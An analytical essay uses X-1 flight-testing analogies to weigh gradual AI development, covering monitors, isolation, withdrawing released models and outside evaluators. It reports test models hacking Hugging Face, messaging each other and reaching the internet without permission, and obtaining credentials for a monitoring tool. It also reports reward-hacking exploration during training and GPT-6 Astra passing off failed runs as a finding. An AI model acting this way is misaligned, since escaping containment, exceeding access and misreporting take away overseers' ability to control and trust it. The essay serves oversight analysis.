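In late May an OpenAI team noticed that models were communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July the company opened a security incident, fixed some of the faults and then resumed testing. The response leaders did not know about the models' unauthorised communication or understand what it meant. The intrusion into Hugging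 Face began within a week.

Signs of trouble therefore appeared about six weeks before the serious harm, as gradualists would expect, but people did not understand them in time. Boaz Barak had conceded that developers might explain away warning signs, but the larger failure at OpenAI seems to have been that one group's observation never reached the people who could act on it. By contrast, when equipment failed on Yeager's second powered flight in the X-1, the NACA's engineers knew at once that they lacked data, and the team repeated the flight.

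OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behaviour. A fair test would use a kind of trouble that the monitor's designers had not seen.

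The investigation also found that, during a training run that contributed to the main model, the model being trained increasingly tried to probe and exploit its surroundings, and the training sometimes rewarded these attempts. This trend resembles the steady weakening of the X-1's elevator, except that nobody was measuring it at the time, although somebody could have.

An unusually large step in capability does not seem to have been the cause. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. The conditions were more unusual, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, allowed some of them a very large amount of reasoning, and set them tasks that might have no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed with each other.

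When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The models behaved very differently at about the same level of capability, much as the DH 108 flew smoothly at Mach 0.88 at high altitude but violently near the ground. Developers who raise capability gradually can miss such differences if they test each model under only one set of conditions.

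Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed afterwards that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

For AI systems that do not hide their intentions, the incident supports the gradualist claim that smaller failures come before catastrophic ones. These models described much of what they were doing in their reasoning, and some objected and refused to take part. The incident does not rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system that was hiding its aims until it could seize control would leave a poorer record. If future investigations keep finding early signs in the records, developers mainly need better organisation. A serious incident with no such signs, even in hindsight, would be strong evidence for the critics.

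### Isolation and altitude

An isolated test environment is supposed to limit the harm if something goes wrong, as thin air was for the X-1. But the environment consists largely of software, and models are getting better at attacking software, so its protection can weaken as they become more capable. The X-1 tests did not have this problem, because the density of the air at 40,000 feet did not depend on the aircraft's speed.

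The models in the July incident also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Staff still stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. But Vincent Conitzer has worried that a system might prevent its own shutdown, and that possibility looks less remote when a model under test can reach the credentials of a tool meant to monitor it.

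OpenAI says it is building stronger isolation and using its own models to attack it continuously in simulated exercises. This is a sensible way to measure the margin, provided the attacking model is at least as capable as the one about to be tested. That condition is hard to meet when the new model is the most capable yet, because the best available attacker is then usually its predecessor. A small step in capability helps, since the predecessor will be only slightly less capable. Developers could also ask outside specialists to try to break the isolation, and delay the next model if they succeed.

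### Withdrawing a released model

An X-1 pilot in trouble could shut down the engine and slow down. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly cut off every user.

In June 2026, Anthropic removed access to Claude Fable and Claude Mythos for all users after the US government objected to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company did this while it sought an agreement, according to the newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and that applying the same standard to every company would effectively stop new releases. The episode shows that even a leading model can technically be withdrawn. It also suggests that a company may not withdraw one voluntarily, because it can disagree with others about how serious the fault is.

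A company can also retreat partway. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. If a problem appears, Anthropic can tighten the safeguards or shorten the list of approved organisations without withdrawing the model completely, though neither step undoes what users have already done with it.

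Developers can't reverse the release of an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and alter the published weights. They can stop offering the download, but they can't recall the copies. Safeguards that users can remove are also no substitute for testing before release.

Open models are now capable enough for this to matter. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

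Mantell and Stewart compare open and closed models on a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity:

| Model | Weights | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Closed | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 160 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 |

Some of these scores depend on only a few tests, but they put the best open model about six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that delay holds, a company that withdraws a model because of its hacking ability gains roughly half a year for vulnerable software to be repaired before others can download a similar model. Unlike a pilot who slowed down, the company cannot permanently restore the earlier level of risk.

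Withdrawing a model is therefore a real safeguard only if defenders work fast enough. Companies could hold drills to measure how quickly they can cut off a model, and researchers could compare the time it takes to fix the weaknesses a new model finds with the time it takes open models to catch up. If the fixes regularly take longer, the decision that matters is whether to train or release the model at all.

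### Monitoring tools as a remedy

The X-1 already had an adjustable stabilizer when its elevator failed. AI developers have several partial remedies for faults in their models, including software that monitors a model's reasoning and limits on what a model can access. A hidden aim is the hardest fault to prepare for because it might not appear in the model's reasoning or in tests.

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network instead of its output. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate some of this activity into ordinary text, and reports that the network can hold information it doesn't write down. In principle, such a tool could detect the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run, which a monitor that reads written reasoning would miss.

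In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools on models in use. But the interpretability team considers the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

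This is credible because Anthropic would have liked to report the opposite. It also supports the argument that protection is falling behind. At the trend of 14 points a year, the index would rise by 21 points in those 18 months:

14 × 1.5 = 21

That is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A monitor that works on today's models would have to keep working, or keep improving, over a change of that size.

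Rare dangers make reliability especially demanding. Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions, and one in 100,000 is dangerous. Its monitor catches 99 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

- Dangerous sessions caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: about 9,999,900 × 0.001 = 10,000

These figures are invented, but they show why even a very good monitor can produce about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Staff who see mostly false alarms may dismiss a real one. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At half an hour each, 10,000 false alarms would take 5,000 hours to check, so the rule is practical only if severe alerts are much rarer than in this example.

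Developers hope that AI will help build better tools, but the work tasks at Epoch give some reason for caution. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A similar error in safety research could make a fault in the test look like a property of the model, or the reverse.

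Blind trials would show whether the remedy is ready. One team would train hidden faults into some copies of a model, and another would search for them with the monitoring tools, without knowing what the faults were or which copies had them. The second team would then have to succeed again on the next model with the tools unchanged. Yeager checked the stabilizer during his climb for the same purpose.

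### Outside evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outsiders see their internal models, but the companies still decide how fast to go, as the Army did with the X-1.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed several companies' most capable internal models early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies provided the models' unedited reasoning and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, independently of public releases. This improves on testing models only before release, since the main model in OpenAI's July incident was never intended for the public. But the companies approved which confidential facts METR could disclose.

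Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. It compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two groups that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

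These arrangements address a serious weakness in the case for gradual development, because the people who judge the evidence usually want to take the next step. They also make it more likely that somebody will connect scattered warnings like those OpenAI missed. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power, since examiners have government authority and METR is present because Anthropic agreed to it. The evaluators can tell the public that a step is unsafe, but they can't stop the company from taking it.

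Their independence will be easier to judge after they have found something embarrassing. The arrangement works if they publish it promptly, with only minor redactions, and the company changes its plans. If unwelcome reports come out late or heavily redacted, outsiders will have little more than the company's word to rely on.

### The cost of slowing down

Whether a developer can afford to pause alone depends partly on how close its rivals are. In late October three companies had models within 3 points of each other on Epoch's index:

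| Company | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |

At the recent rate, progress of three points takes about two and a half months. A leading company that stopped for three months while the other two continued could expect to fall from first to last.

OpenAI's response to the July incident suggests that a company may be able to pause briefly for safety without losing its position. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and delayed GPT-6 Astra. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI released Astra in September, and the model took first place on Epoch's index despite the delay. This is only one case, and much of Astra's training may have been finished before the pause.

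Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, reported on 30 November, is a harder test because OpenAI had just drawn roughly level with it. If Anthropic waits until its safeguards are ready and remains among the leaders, the claim that no company can slow down alone without falling behind will be much weaker. The case for binding rules on every developer will be stronger if Anthropic resumes early because a rival has moved ahead.
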